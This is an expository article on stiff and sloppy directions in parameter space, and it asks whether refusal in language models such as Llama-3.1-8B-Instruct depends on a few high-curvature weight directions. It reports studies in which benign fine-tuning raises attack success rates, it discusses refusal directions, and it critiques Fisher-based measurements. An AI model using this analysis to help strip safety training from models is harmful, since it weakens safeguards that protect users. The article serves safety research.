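# Do safety-relevant behaviours in neural networks lie along a few stiff directions?

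## What stiff and sloppy directions are, and what the question asks

Stiff and sloppy directions are two kinds of change to a model with many adjustable numbers. A small step along a stiff direction changes the model's output a lot, while even a large step along a sloppy direction barely changes it. The terms come from physicists and biologists in the 2000s, who were fitting large models of living cells to limited data. Researchers studying the safety of AI language models have since used the same mathematics to ask whether behaviours such as refusing dangerous requests, telling the truth and deferring to the people in charge depend on a few stiff directions. If they do, that would help explain why safeguards sometimes break so easily, and both developers trying to protect the safeguards and attackers trying to break them would know which directions to target.

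### Language models and their safeguards

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. An optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to all of them so that the training text becomes more probable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta that safety researchers often study, has about eight billion parameters.

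The model gets its general abilities from a long first stage of training on a large amount of text. Safety training comes afterwards. The simplest method is to show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers may also show it pairs of answers and train it to make the better one more likely.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset and for a particular job. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the form of the change but does not by itself steer it away from any particular direction.

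Researchers test a safeguard by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a judge, usually another language model, mark each answer safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the attack success rate, or ASR. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 everyday instructions with no harmful content, which is called benign fine-tuning. The ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model lost most of its refusals but kept most of its general knowledge, though its score on MMLU, a test of that knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Stiff directions are a tempting explanation because so little data caused such a large change in safety.

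### Where the idea comes from

Biologists describe the chemistry inside a cell with differential equations. These contain dozens of rate constants, most of which are very hard to measure individually, so biologists fit them all together to whatever data they have. One such model, of how rat cells respond to growth factors, had 48 parameters and was fitted to 68 data points. After the fit, every parameter was still uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model made precise predictions, some of which experiments confirmed. The data had determined a few combinations of the parameters, while other combinations could change without affecting the output.

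Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, tested whether that model was unusual. For each of seventeen published models, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters, they defined a score for how much the output changes as the parameters move away from their published values. The second derivatives of such a score form a matrix, the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction, which determines how fast the score rises. The eigenvalues spanned many powers of ten in all seventeen models, and a factor of more than a million in all but one. The distance one can move before the output changes by a given amount is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, so a factor of a million in curvature means a factor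 of a thousand in distance.

The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, rather than split into a few large ones and many tiny ones. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, a review by Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), describes each combination as less important than the one before by a fixed factor. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, the first makes up 90% of the total, but there is still no gap at which to separate stiff directions from sloppy ones. Any count of stiff directions therefore depends on a chosen threshold. Guo and colleagues, for example, define an effective dimension as the smallest number of leading eigenvalues whose sum reaches a chosen share of the total.

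The stiff directions did not line up with individual parameters either. Most of the eigenvectors that Gutenkunst and colleagues found mixed many parameters. Moving along a stiff direction might mean raising one parameter by some amount and lowering two others by half as much. A search that tests a language model's weights one by one for "safety weights" could miss such a combination.

Sloppiness is common but not universal. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey et al., 2007) found it in a sum of 48 decaying exponentials but not in fitting a plane to data, where all directions matter about equally. Deep neural networks show similar sloppiness, which *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty et al., 2025) traces to the structure of the data and the task.

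Sloppiness can also look like robustness. In a 48-parameter model of how a fly embryo forms its segments, about one random parameter setting in 200 gives the right pattern. If all 48 parameters mattered equally, each would need about a 90% chance of landing in an acceptable range, which seems surprisingly high. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, point out that if only five combinations of parameters matter, a 35% chance for each gives the same result.

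### A worked example

A model with two parameters is enough to see all this in numbers. Let

y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt),

the sum of two decaying quantities, which Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, also use as their first illustration. Set a = 1 and b = 1.2, and record y at times 1, 2 and 3. The outputs are 0.669, 0.226 and 0.077.

The sensitivity of each output to each parameter is a derivative, −t·exp(−at) for a and −t·exp(−bt) for b. Put these in a table J with three rows (the times) and two columns (the parameters):

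| Time | Change in y per unit of a | Change in y per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.368 | −0.301 |
| 2 | −0.271 | −0.181 |
| 3 | −0.149 | −0.082 |

The two columns have nearly the same shape, so the effect of raising a is hard to tell from the effect of raising b. For a small change Δθ of the parameters, the sum of the squared changes in the output is Δθᵀ(JᵀJ)Δθ, where

JᵀJ = [0.231, 0.172; 0.172, 0.130].

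This matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.360 along the direction (0.80, 0.60), in which both rates rise together, and an eigenvalue of 0.00128 along (0.60, −0.80), in which one rises while the other falls. Roughly speaking, the data determine the sum of the rates well but their difference poorly.

A step of length 0.1 along the stiff direction changes a to 1.08 and b to 1.26, and the outputs drop to 0.623, 0.196 and 0.062. A step of the same length along the sloppy direction changes a to 1.06 and b to 1.12, and leaves the outputs almost unchanged at 0.673, 0.226 and 0.076. The eigenvalues differ by a factor of 280, which suggests that a step along the sloppy direction would have to be about 17 times as long to change the outputs by the same amount. The example is still only mildly sloppy. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) gives a rule of thumb that a model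 is sloppy if its smallest eigenvalue is no more than about a thousandth of its largest, and here it is 3.6 thousandths.

### The Fisher matrix and its quadratic rule

A language model's output is a probability distribution over answers, so squared differences will not do. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x. Draw answers from the original model, and ask how much log-probability they lose, on average, when the parameters move by Δθ:

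D = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ+Δθ(y|x)].

For a small move, expand the second logarithm to second order:

log π_θ+Δθ ≈ log π_θ + sᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where s is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the parameters and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The average of s is zero. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the parameters are, so gains on some answers cancel losses on others. By the same argument the average of H equals minus the average of ssᵀ. What remains is

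D ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F = E[ssᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix. In the example with two exponentials, F equals JᵀJ if each measurement has Gaussian noise with unit variance. Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, a step of length α changes the output distribution by ½λα², so doubling the step quadruples the change. A stiff direction is one with a large λ.

The rule is a local approximation, and it is least reliable along sloppy directions, where it predicts the least change. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* explains that the quadratic term is tiny along these directions, so the higher-order terms that the rule drops eventually limit how far the parameters can go. A direction that looks sloppy at the starting point may not stay sloppy over a long fine-tuning run. The rule is also hard to apply to large models. For eight billion parameters, F would have about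 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers can only estimate blocks or compressed sketches of it.

The eigenvalues also depend on the parameters' units. Transtrum and colleagues note that changing a rate constant's units from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column of the matrix by 1,000 without changing any predictions. Curvature comparisons are most meaningful when both values come from the same model in the same coordinates.

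### Stiff for which behaviour?

Whether a direction is stiff depends on which output is measured. If the instrument in the two-exponential example recorded the difference, exp(−at) − exp(−bt), instead of the sum, the eigenvalues would stay the same, but the stiff direction would become (0.80, −0.60) and the sloppy one (0.60, 0.80). Moving the two rates in opposite directions, which had little effect on the sum, would have the largest effect on the difference.

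Which directions are stiff depends on the conditions as well as the choice of output. In a model of a bacterium's daily clock, Daniels and colleagues found that the region of acceptable parameters shifts and rotates as the temperature changes. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Think before you fit* that parameters that don't matter for the data at hand can become critical when the model has to predict something else.

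For a language model, the conditions are the prompts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill its own Fisher matrix, averaged over the prompts that call on that skill. The safety Fisher is the matrix for harmful prompts, with refusals as the answers. A direction can be stiff for refusing to explain how to make a weapon and sloppy for solving equations, or the reverse. It might also be stiff for one kind of harmful request and sloppy for another.

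A direction can be stiff by the Fisher matrix without changing the attack success rate. KL divergence measures any change in the distribution of answers, including a switch from one polite refusal to another, while the attack success rate counts only answers the judge labels unsafe. Similarly, Daniels and colleagues observe that in the fly embryo, preserving the full time course of every molecule constrains the parameters much more than preserving the final pattern.

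### Three claims in one question

The statement that safety "lies along a few stiff directions" combines three claims. Safety depends on few directions, it is highly sensitive to movement along them, and the directions are specific to safety, meaning that moving along them does not affect other abilities.

The older literature already distinguishes the first two claims. According to *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016), sloppiness concerns the spread of the eigenvalues, whatever their scale, whereas parameters cannot be measured when eigenvalues are small in absolute terms. Quinn and colleagues give the example of the standard cosmological model, which has a sloppy spectrum even though measurements of the cosmic microwave background are precise enough to determine all its parameters. Even the model's sloppiest direction noticeably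 affects its predictions. The term "low-rank", which recurs in work on language models, relates only to the first claim. It means that a few directions capture almost all of a matrix's action, however large or small that action is.

Specificity needs a second matrix, because it compares safety with something else. Imagine a model in which two parameters, u and v, affect safety, and give each of them a curvature for safety and a curvature for some useful ability, say arithmetic. Any one of the claims can then hold alone:

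| Safety curvature along u and v | Arithmetic curvature along u and v | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0 | 100 and 100 | Few directions only |
| 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | High sensitivity only |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 and 0 | Specificity only |
| 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | All three |

By the quadratic rule, a step of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 changes the output distribution by 0.5, which is a large change. The same step along a direction with curvature 0.01 changes it by 0.00005, which is too small to notice. In the first row, safety depends only on u, but arithmetic would be badly damaged long before refusal suffered. In the second row, safety is fragile and there is no small set of directions to guard. In the third row, arithmetic depends on other parameters in the model, so u and v affect only safety, and only weakly.

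People usually have the last row in mind, and it is the only one in which a developer could freeze a single direction and keep the safeguard without losing anything. If the directions were few and sensitive but arithmetic also depended on them, freezing them would interfere with useful training. Evidence for one of the three claims is often presented as if it also supported the other two.

### Weights and activations

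The discussion so far concerns weight space, whose coordinates are the model's parameters. Fine-tuning moves the model through this space. Much of the best-known work on refusal is about activation space instead. As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers called its activations, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. The refusal direction is a vector in activation space that influences whether the model declines a request.

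A single direction in activation space corresponds to many directions in weight space. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Adding ucᵀ to W, for any vector c, moves the layer's output along u by an amount equal to the dot product of c and x. If c has 4,096 entries, one activation direction corresponds to 4,096 independent weight directions in that matrix, and a model has hundreds of matrices.

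Activation space and weight space are still related. Springer and colleagues prove that if the gradients for safe answers concentrate in a few dimensions of a layer's representation space, the Fisher matrix is also low-rank. That rank is low relative to the millions of entries in a weight matrix, but it may still be in the thousands. They add that activations show which parts of the representation are sensitive, but measuring the curvature requires the Fisher matrix. Finding that a single vector switches refusal on and off is therefore evidence of few directions in activation space, but it doesn't measure how far fine-tuning must move the weights before refusal fails.

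## The curvature of trained networks in general

Researchers had measured the curvature of neural networks for years before anyone applied the idea to refusal. They usually used the training loss averaged over ordinary data, so the stiff directions they found are the ones that matter for classifying images or predicting text.

### A bulk and a few outliers

In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues studied the eigenvalues of the Hessian in trained image classifiers. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) summarises their findings. Most eigenvalues form a bulk near zero, separate from a small group of much larger positive ones, the outliers. There are about as many outliers as classes in the data, so a network that sorts handwritten digits has around ten. Vardan Papyan and others later found the same split in larger vision models.

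In a classifier, a gap in curvature separates the stiff directions from the rest, so the number of stiff directions depends less on where one puts the threshold than it did in the biological models, which had no such gap.

A toy model from Gur-Ari and colleagues shows how the number of large Hessian eigenvalues can depend on the number of classes. All the data of one class sit at μ₁ and all the data of the other at μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular vectors in d dimensions. A linear classifier has one weight vector per class, θ₁ and θ₂, and therefore 2d parameters. But its loss depends only on (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂, so the Hessian has two positive eigenvalues and the other 2d − 2 are zero, however large d is.

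### Estimating a matrix too large to store

For a large network, researchers never write out the Hessian H. They compute its product with a chosen vector v, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

This takes two gradient computations. The step ε must be small enough for the formula to be accurate but large enough to limit rounding errors. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) tried several values of ε on a language model with 160 million parameters. The spectrum had clear outliers for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

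Lanczos iteration uses such products to estimate eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, subtracts the components along the earlier vectors, rescales the remainder to length one and repeats. After m rounds this gives a small m by m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H, the extreme ones first. Each approximate eigenvalue has a weight that estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near it. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), m rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten rounds cover a factor of 100 and 1,200 rounds a factor of 1.4 million.

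Rounding errors also make the vectors drift from perpendicular, and the method then returns copies of eigenvalues already found. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several of these "ghosts" within 25 rounds on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Keeping every vector and correcting for the drift solves the problem, but Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes of memory to do this for a model with only 168 million parameters.

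A cheaper approach handles one weight matrix at a time. On a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors: the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradient g at its output. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) averages the two parts separately and combines them:

F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ].

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this means storing 34 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

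Such block-wise estimates ignore interactions between blocks. Granziol and Juarev measured the resulting error, using whole layers as blocks. They multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter model by a random vector, first with all layers moving together and then with one layer at a time. The layer-by-layer result had a relative error of 0.94. For a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the error was 1.21, and the two results pointed in almost unrelated directions. A block is still exact for changes only within it, but fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once.

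The Fisher matrix's eigenvalues can also be estimated from the gradients of individual examples. With n examples, its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the n by n table of dot products between the gradients, divided by n. A random projection shortens each gradient from billions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand and roughly preserves those dot products. However, n gradients give at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so an estimate from 100 gradients will look low-rank even if the full Fisher matrix is not.

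The Fisher matrix also depends on the choice of answers. The true Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model's own distribution, while the empirical Fisher matrix uses answers from a dataset. Suppose a model has one parameter w and says yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its true Fisher value is p(1 − p), but if the dataset's answer is always yes, its empirical value is (1 − p)².

| Probability of yes | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
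|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The empirical Fisher mixes curvature with how badly the model fits the given answers. To avoid this, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) samples answers from the model, which also removes the need for labels. The safety Fisher involves the same choice between given and sampled answers.

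### Curvature depends on coordinates

Like a change of units, rescaling a network's weights can alter the eigenvalues without altering its output. Take the function f = w₁w₂x and the loss ½(f − 1)² at x = 1. Multiplying w₁ by a and dividing w₂ by a leaves f unchanged for every x. Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the fit is perfect, the Hessian becomes

[1/a², 1; 1, a²],

which has eigenvalues a² + 1/a² and 0.

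| a | w₁ and w₂ | Nonzero eigenvalue | Stiff direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | 2 and 0.5 | 4.25 | (0.24, 0.97) |
| 10 | 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | (0.01, 1.00) |

All three rows compute the same function, but the loss is 50 times as sharp in the last row as in the first, and the stiff direction has changed from an even mixture of the weights to almost pure w₂. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow the same kind of rescaling. In standard attention, multiplying the query matrix by a and dividing the key matrix by a leaves every output unchanged.

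Rescaling the weights changes the curvature, but a step rescaled with them has the same effect on the output. Curvature is therefore informative only together with how far the optimiser moves in the same coordinates. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size, so in effect it trains in rescaled coordinates. Meterez and colleagues measured each spectrum with and without Adam's rescaling.

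### What language models look like

Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, on 3 billion tokens. Predicting the next token is classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary, here 8,192. In runs with small and medium batches of training text, the spectrum split at about that number. The directions above the split lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the final matrix that gives each token its score. The pattern from image classifiers seems to carry over, but with thousands of stiff directions instead of a few. With the largest batches the split disappeared, which they attribute to Adam's rescaling.

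Below the split there is no further gap, and the eigenvalues follow a power law. In the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the true Fisher matrix for next-token prediction, the i-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/i, so the eigenvalues from the 100,000th to the millionth add up to about as much as those from the millionth to the ten-millionth. The corresponding directions are spread over all the layers, roughly in proportion to layer size.

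The Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix plus a term that can make some eigenvalues negative, and the loss curves downwards along the corresponding directions. With Adam's rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at the medium batch size and considerably larger at the largest batch size. Their directions lay almost entirely in the weight matrices that carry activations into each feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that rarely activate. The gradients for these neurons are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a number close to zero. If so, the extreme eigenvalues come mostly from Adam's rescaling of the coordinates.

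The same experiments tested how long a quadratic approximation to the loss stays accurate. Meterez and colleagues stopped training at ten checkpoints, replaced the loss with a quadratic and continued for another 10% of the original token budget. The quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the budget from the halfway checkpoint, and for between 8.4% and 10% from the checkpoint at 90%. The later result is encouraging for applying the quadratic rule to finished models. However, the extra training used the same kind of data as before, and the approximation could fail sooner when fine-tuning on something new.

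For larger models the measurements are much coarser. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on short Wikipedia passages and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They interpret these as directions of steep descent, a sign that the model has not memorised the text, but call the plot "only indicative" because they ran ten Lanczos rounds without re-orthogonalising the vectors. Granziol had earlier found eigenvalues as low as −82,000 in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, also with ten rounds. Only about 10⁻¹⁰ of the spectral weight lay away from zero, which would correspond to about seven directions out of 70 billion. But ten rounds return only ten values, far too few to establish how many stiff directions there are.

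The data used to measure curvature probably explain some of the negative values. For Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data are public, Granziol found that the negative values disappeared when he used more of the training data but remained when he used other text.

### Why the spectrum has this shape

One explanation is that the data and the task are close to low-dimensional. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of about 150,000 snapshots of image classifiers trained in 2,296 configurations. These predictions lie in a space of 450,000 dimensions, yet three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between them, and fifty captured 98%. The networks differed in architecture, size and optimiser, so they mainly had the task in common.

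Deep networks can fit even random labels, so limited flexibility cannot explain why their curvature varies so widely between directions. Mao and colleagues (2025) work out the mathematics for linear models instead. Let K be the matrix of correlations between the inputs. Each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K by 1 − αλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues start at 1 and each is smaller than the last by a factor of e. With α = 0.5, a thousand steps remove virtually all of the error along the first eigenvector but leave 94% of it along the tenth. For real images, text and sounds, the eigenvalues of K decay over a very wide range. The Hessian of the squared error has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K, so the curvature varies over that range too.

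An experiment with a tiny network fits this account. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, slightly changed the starting weights and measured how this changed the trained weights. Along about 3,000 of 4,810 directions (the bulk), training left the change almost untouched. Shuffling the labels gave similar bulk directions, but replacing the images with white noise made the bulk nearly disappear. Moving the trained weights along bulk directions hardly affected predictions on ordinary test images, but it did affect predictions on noise and on images with inverted colours.

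Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, proposes a symmetry-based explanation for the outliers and bulk of the Hessian's spectrum. Slightly changing the architecture or the data gives an idealised configuration, close to the trained network, where the Hessian is highly symmetric. If k classes are interchangeable, for instance, k − 1 directions must share one eigenvalue because no class can have a curvature of its own. The real network breaks the symmetry a little, which splits the shared eigenvalue into k − 1 separate outliers. Symmetry also forces many eigenvalues to be zero in the idealised configuration, and these become the bulk in the real network.

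Arjevani argues against the alternatives by noting that the pattern already appears in very small networks, where theories of large random matrices explain little. The bulk also remains when there are more examples than parameters, so it is not just the result of too little data. He analyses small three-layer networks in detail but gives only brief sketches for transformers. His account is largely compatible with the one based on data, since the task determines the number of outliers in both.

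### Does training happen in the stiff directions?

Gur-Ari and colleagues also found that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies almost entirely within the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. This subspace changed little over hundreds of steps or more. They suggested that learning may happen mostly within it. If so, the stiff directions would be the natural place to look for the changes fine-tuning makes.

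Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch, until the top subspace held over 95% of the gradient's length. When they then kept only the part of each update inside that subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they kept only the small remainder, training worked as well as it did with full updates. They saw similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimisers.

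Their toy example shows how the gradient can align with a stiff direction while progress comes from another. Let the loss be ½(1000x² + y²), a narrow valley with its floor along y, and suppose noise has moved x to 0.01 while y is still 1. The gradient is (10, 1), almost entirely along the stiff direction x, but x contributes only 0.05 to the remaining loss and y contributes 0.5. Steps along x mostly undo the effect of the latest noise, and progress comes from the slow movement along y. The alignment disappeared with full batches and small steps, which remove the noise.

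In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) derive conditions on the step size for a quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature λ, distance c from the minimum and gradient noise of variance κ², a step of size η lowers the expected loss only if η < 2λc²/(λ²c² + κ²). Near the minimum, c is small and the noise makes this limit tiny. They prove that when the gap in the spectrum is wide enough, some step sizes raise the loss within the stiff subspace and lower it outside.

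Meterez and colleagues' measurements of language models support Song's side. In the part of the tail they could resolve, the loss that training could still remove along each direction fell only slowly with the direction's stiffness rank i, roughly as i^−0.1 or i^−0.2. If that held throughout the first ten million directions, the stiffest 100,000 of them would account for only about 2% of their total removable loss. Training may therefore make most of its progress outside the stiff directions, so finding that a safeguard has stiff directions would not show that fine-tuning moves along them.

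### Different abilities at different curvatures

Merullo and colleagues asked which abilities depend on which part of the curvature spectrum. They split weight matrices in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, into components ordered by curvature, which they estimated using K-FAC on about 20 million tokens. In three late layers, they kept the stiffest components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

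| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit impaired recall of rarely mentioned facts more than recall of common ones.

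Memorised text depends on sloppy directions, even though earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, because sloppiness here refers to the curvature of the loss averaged over many examples. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, along which the loss on that passage has curvature 100 and the loss on the others is flat. The average loss then has a curvature of only 0.1 along each of these directions, while a direction with curvature 10 for every passage still has curvature 10 in the average.

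Deleting a component is a large change, so low curvature did not guarantee that the model would work well without it. The average also depends on the mix of text. Few ordinary passages call for a refusal, so directions that strongly affect refusals could look sloppy in a measurement like this one.

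## How the curvature of refusal is measured

To find the directions that matter for refusing, researchers have to compute curvature on prompts that call for a refusal. Guo and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tracked the curvature as they gave the model extra safety training and fine-tuned it on harmless data. A few directions accounted for much of the curvature. But safety training made the curvature very low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safeguard is stiff.

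### From 100 refusals to a spectrum

Each of the model's 32 layers has seven large weight matrices, four in the attention part (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward part (up, gate and down). Guo and colleagues treated each matrix as a separate block. They took 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, and for each pair computed the gradient g of the refusal's log-probability with respect to each block's weights. The curvature estimate for a block is the average of ggᵀ over the 100 pairs. For comparison, they did the same with 100 science exam questions from SciQ, each paired with its correct answer.

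GPT-4o wrote the refusals, so this is an empirical Fisher matrix, not the true one. The prompts came from the same set of about 10,000 that the team used for the extra safety training.

To measure how concentrated the curvature is, they defined the ratio

R(k) = (sum of the top k eigenvalues in every block) / (sum of the top 64 eigenvalues in every block).

The table gives the values for the model before the extra safety training. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

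| Ratio | Layer 29 | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(1), refusals | 0.626 | 0.718 | 0.431 | 0.491 |
| R(1), science | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.271 |
| R(5), refusals | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| R(5), science | 0.397 | 0.473 | 0.365 | 0.516 |

The top eigenvalue held about half of the measured curvature for refusals (R(1) = 0.491) and about a quarter for science questions. However, R(1) counts one direction in each of the model's 224 blocks, so this result is compatible with a couple of hundred separate directions in the whole model. The block-wise method can't show how they combine.

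The team also estimated a rank with a form of the Kaiser criterion, counting the eigenvalues that exceed the average (the total divided by the matrix's dimension). The count was 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions. Both are small, and their difference is much less striking than the difference in R(1).

### What 100 gradients can show

Some of the apparent low rank comes from the sample size, because 100 gradients give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, while a feed-forward block in this model has 58.7 million weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that a stable estimate of the Hessian for a fine-tuning task took about 500 examples. But the limit of 100 eigenvalues was the same for refusals and science questions, so it can't explain why the curvature was more concentrated for refusals.

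Similarity between the gradients could explain it. Suppose all 100 gradients have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity c. One eigenvalue is then proportional to 1 + 99c and the other 99 are proportional to 1 − c, which gives

R(1) = (1 + 99c) / (64 + 36c).

R(1) is 0.016 when the gradients are perpendicular. It rises to 0.27, the value for science questions, when their similarity is 0.18, and to 0.49, the value for refusals, when their similarity is 0.37. A single example with an unusually long gradient could also produce a value as high as the one for refusals. If the gradients are perpendicular but one is eight times as long as the rest, R(1) is 64/127, or about 0.50.

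Refusals might well have similar gradients because their wording is similar. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) notes that refusals often open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and finds that safety-trained models differ from their versions without safety training mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Answers to science questions vary from one question to the next. Refusals therefore differ from SciQ answers both in subject and in how uniform their wording is.

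The use of GPT-4o's refusals adds a related problem. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, split the empirical Fisher matrix into two parts:

average of ggᵀ = covariance of the gradients + ḡḡᵀ,

where ḡ is the mean gradient. The last term has rank one. It would vanish, on average, if the answers were drawn from the model itself, because the average gradient over a model's own answers is zero. But if GPT-4o tends to write "I'm sorry" where Llama would write something else, all 100 gradients share a push towards GPT-4o's wording. The stiffest direction could then be largely a matter of style. Sampling one answer per prompt from the model would avoid this at the same cost, as Kunstner and colleagues point out.

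Wording probably doesn't explain everything, though. *GradSafe* (2024) detects dangerous prompts by attaching the same short reply to every prompt and comparing the resulting gradients with those of known dangerous prompts. On a test set of safe and unsafe prompts, where a perfect score is 1, it scored 0.936 with the reply "Sure" and 0.914 with "I'm sorry", but only 0.687 with the neutral reply "I". Because the reply was the same for safe and unsafe prompts, the gradients must also carry information about the prompt. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the gradients of unsafe prompts with compliant replies as pointing in similar directions, and those of safe prompts as less similar to them.

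A better control for the Fisher measurement would be to pair the same refusals with harmless prompts and recompute R(1). If R(1) stayed near 0.49, the concentration would depend little on whether the prompts were harmful.

### Other measurements on safety data

Other groups report the same steep decline in the eigenvalues, mostly with the same kind of estimate. Springer and colleagues saw it with 100 safe completions from a different dataset, BeaverTails. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) found that the top 32 eigenvectors accounted for more than 85% of the total in most blocks of a Llama 3 model. Eigenvectors estimated from separate parts of the data had an average cosine similarity above 0.95 in layers 10 to 28, so a single odd example probably doesn't explain the decline in those layers. Shared wording still could, since every part of the data may contain the same stock phrases.

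In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used 500 examples and also reported a sharply decaying spectrum. The examples included both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts, so the result is not purely about refusal. They measured curvature only for the parameters of LoRA's two thin matrices, and they acknowledge that the empirical Fisher is a biased estimate. LoRA normally starts with one of these matrices at zero, which makes the gradient for the other matrix zero. An estimate taken at that starting point would therefore give no curvature for about half of the parameters, whatever the data.

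*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) computed the gradient of a single refusal and its singular values in each weight matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 20 held 92% of the sum of squares. But a weight matrix's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens, and any short text gives a low-rank gradient. The singular values also don't measure the rank of the curvature. The Fisher matrix built from one refusal has only one nonzero eigenvalue, whatever these singular values are.

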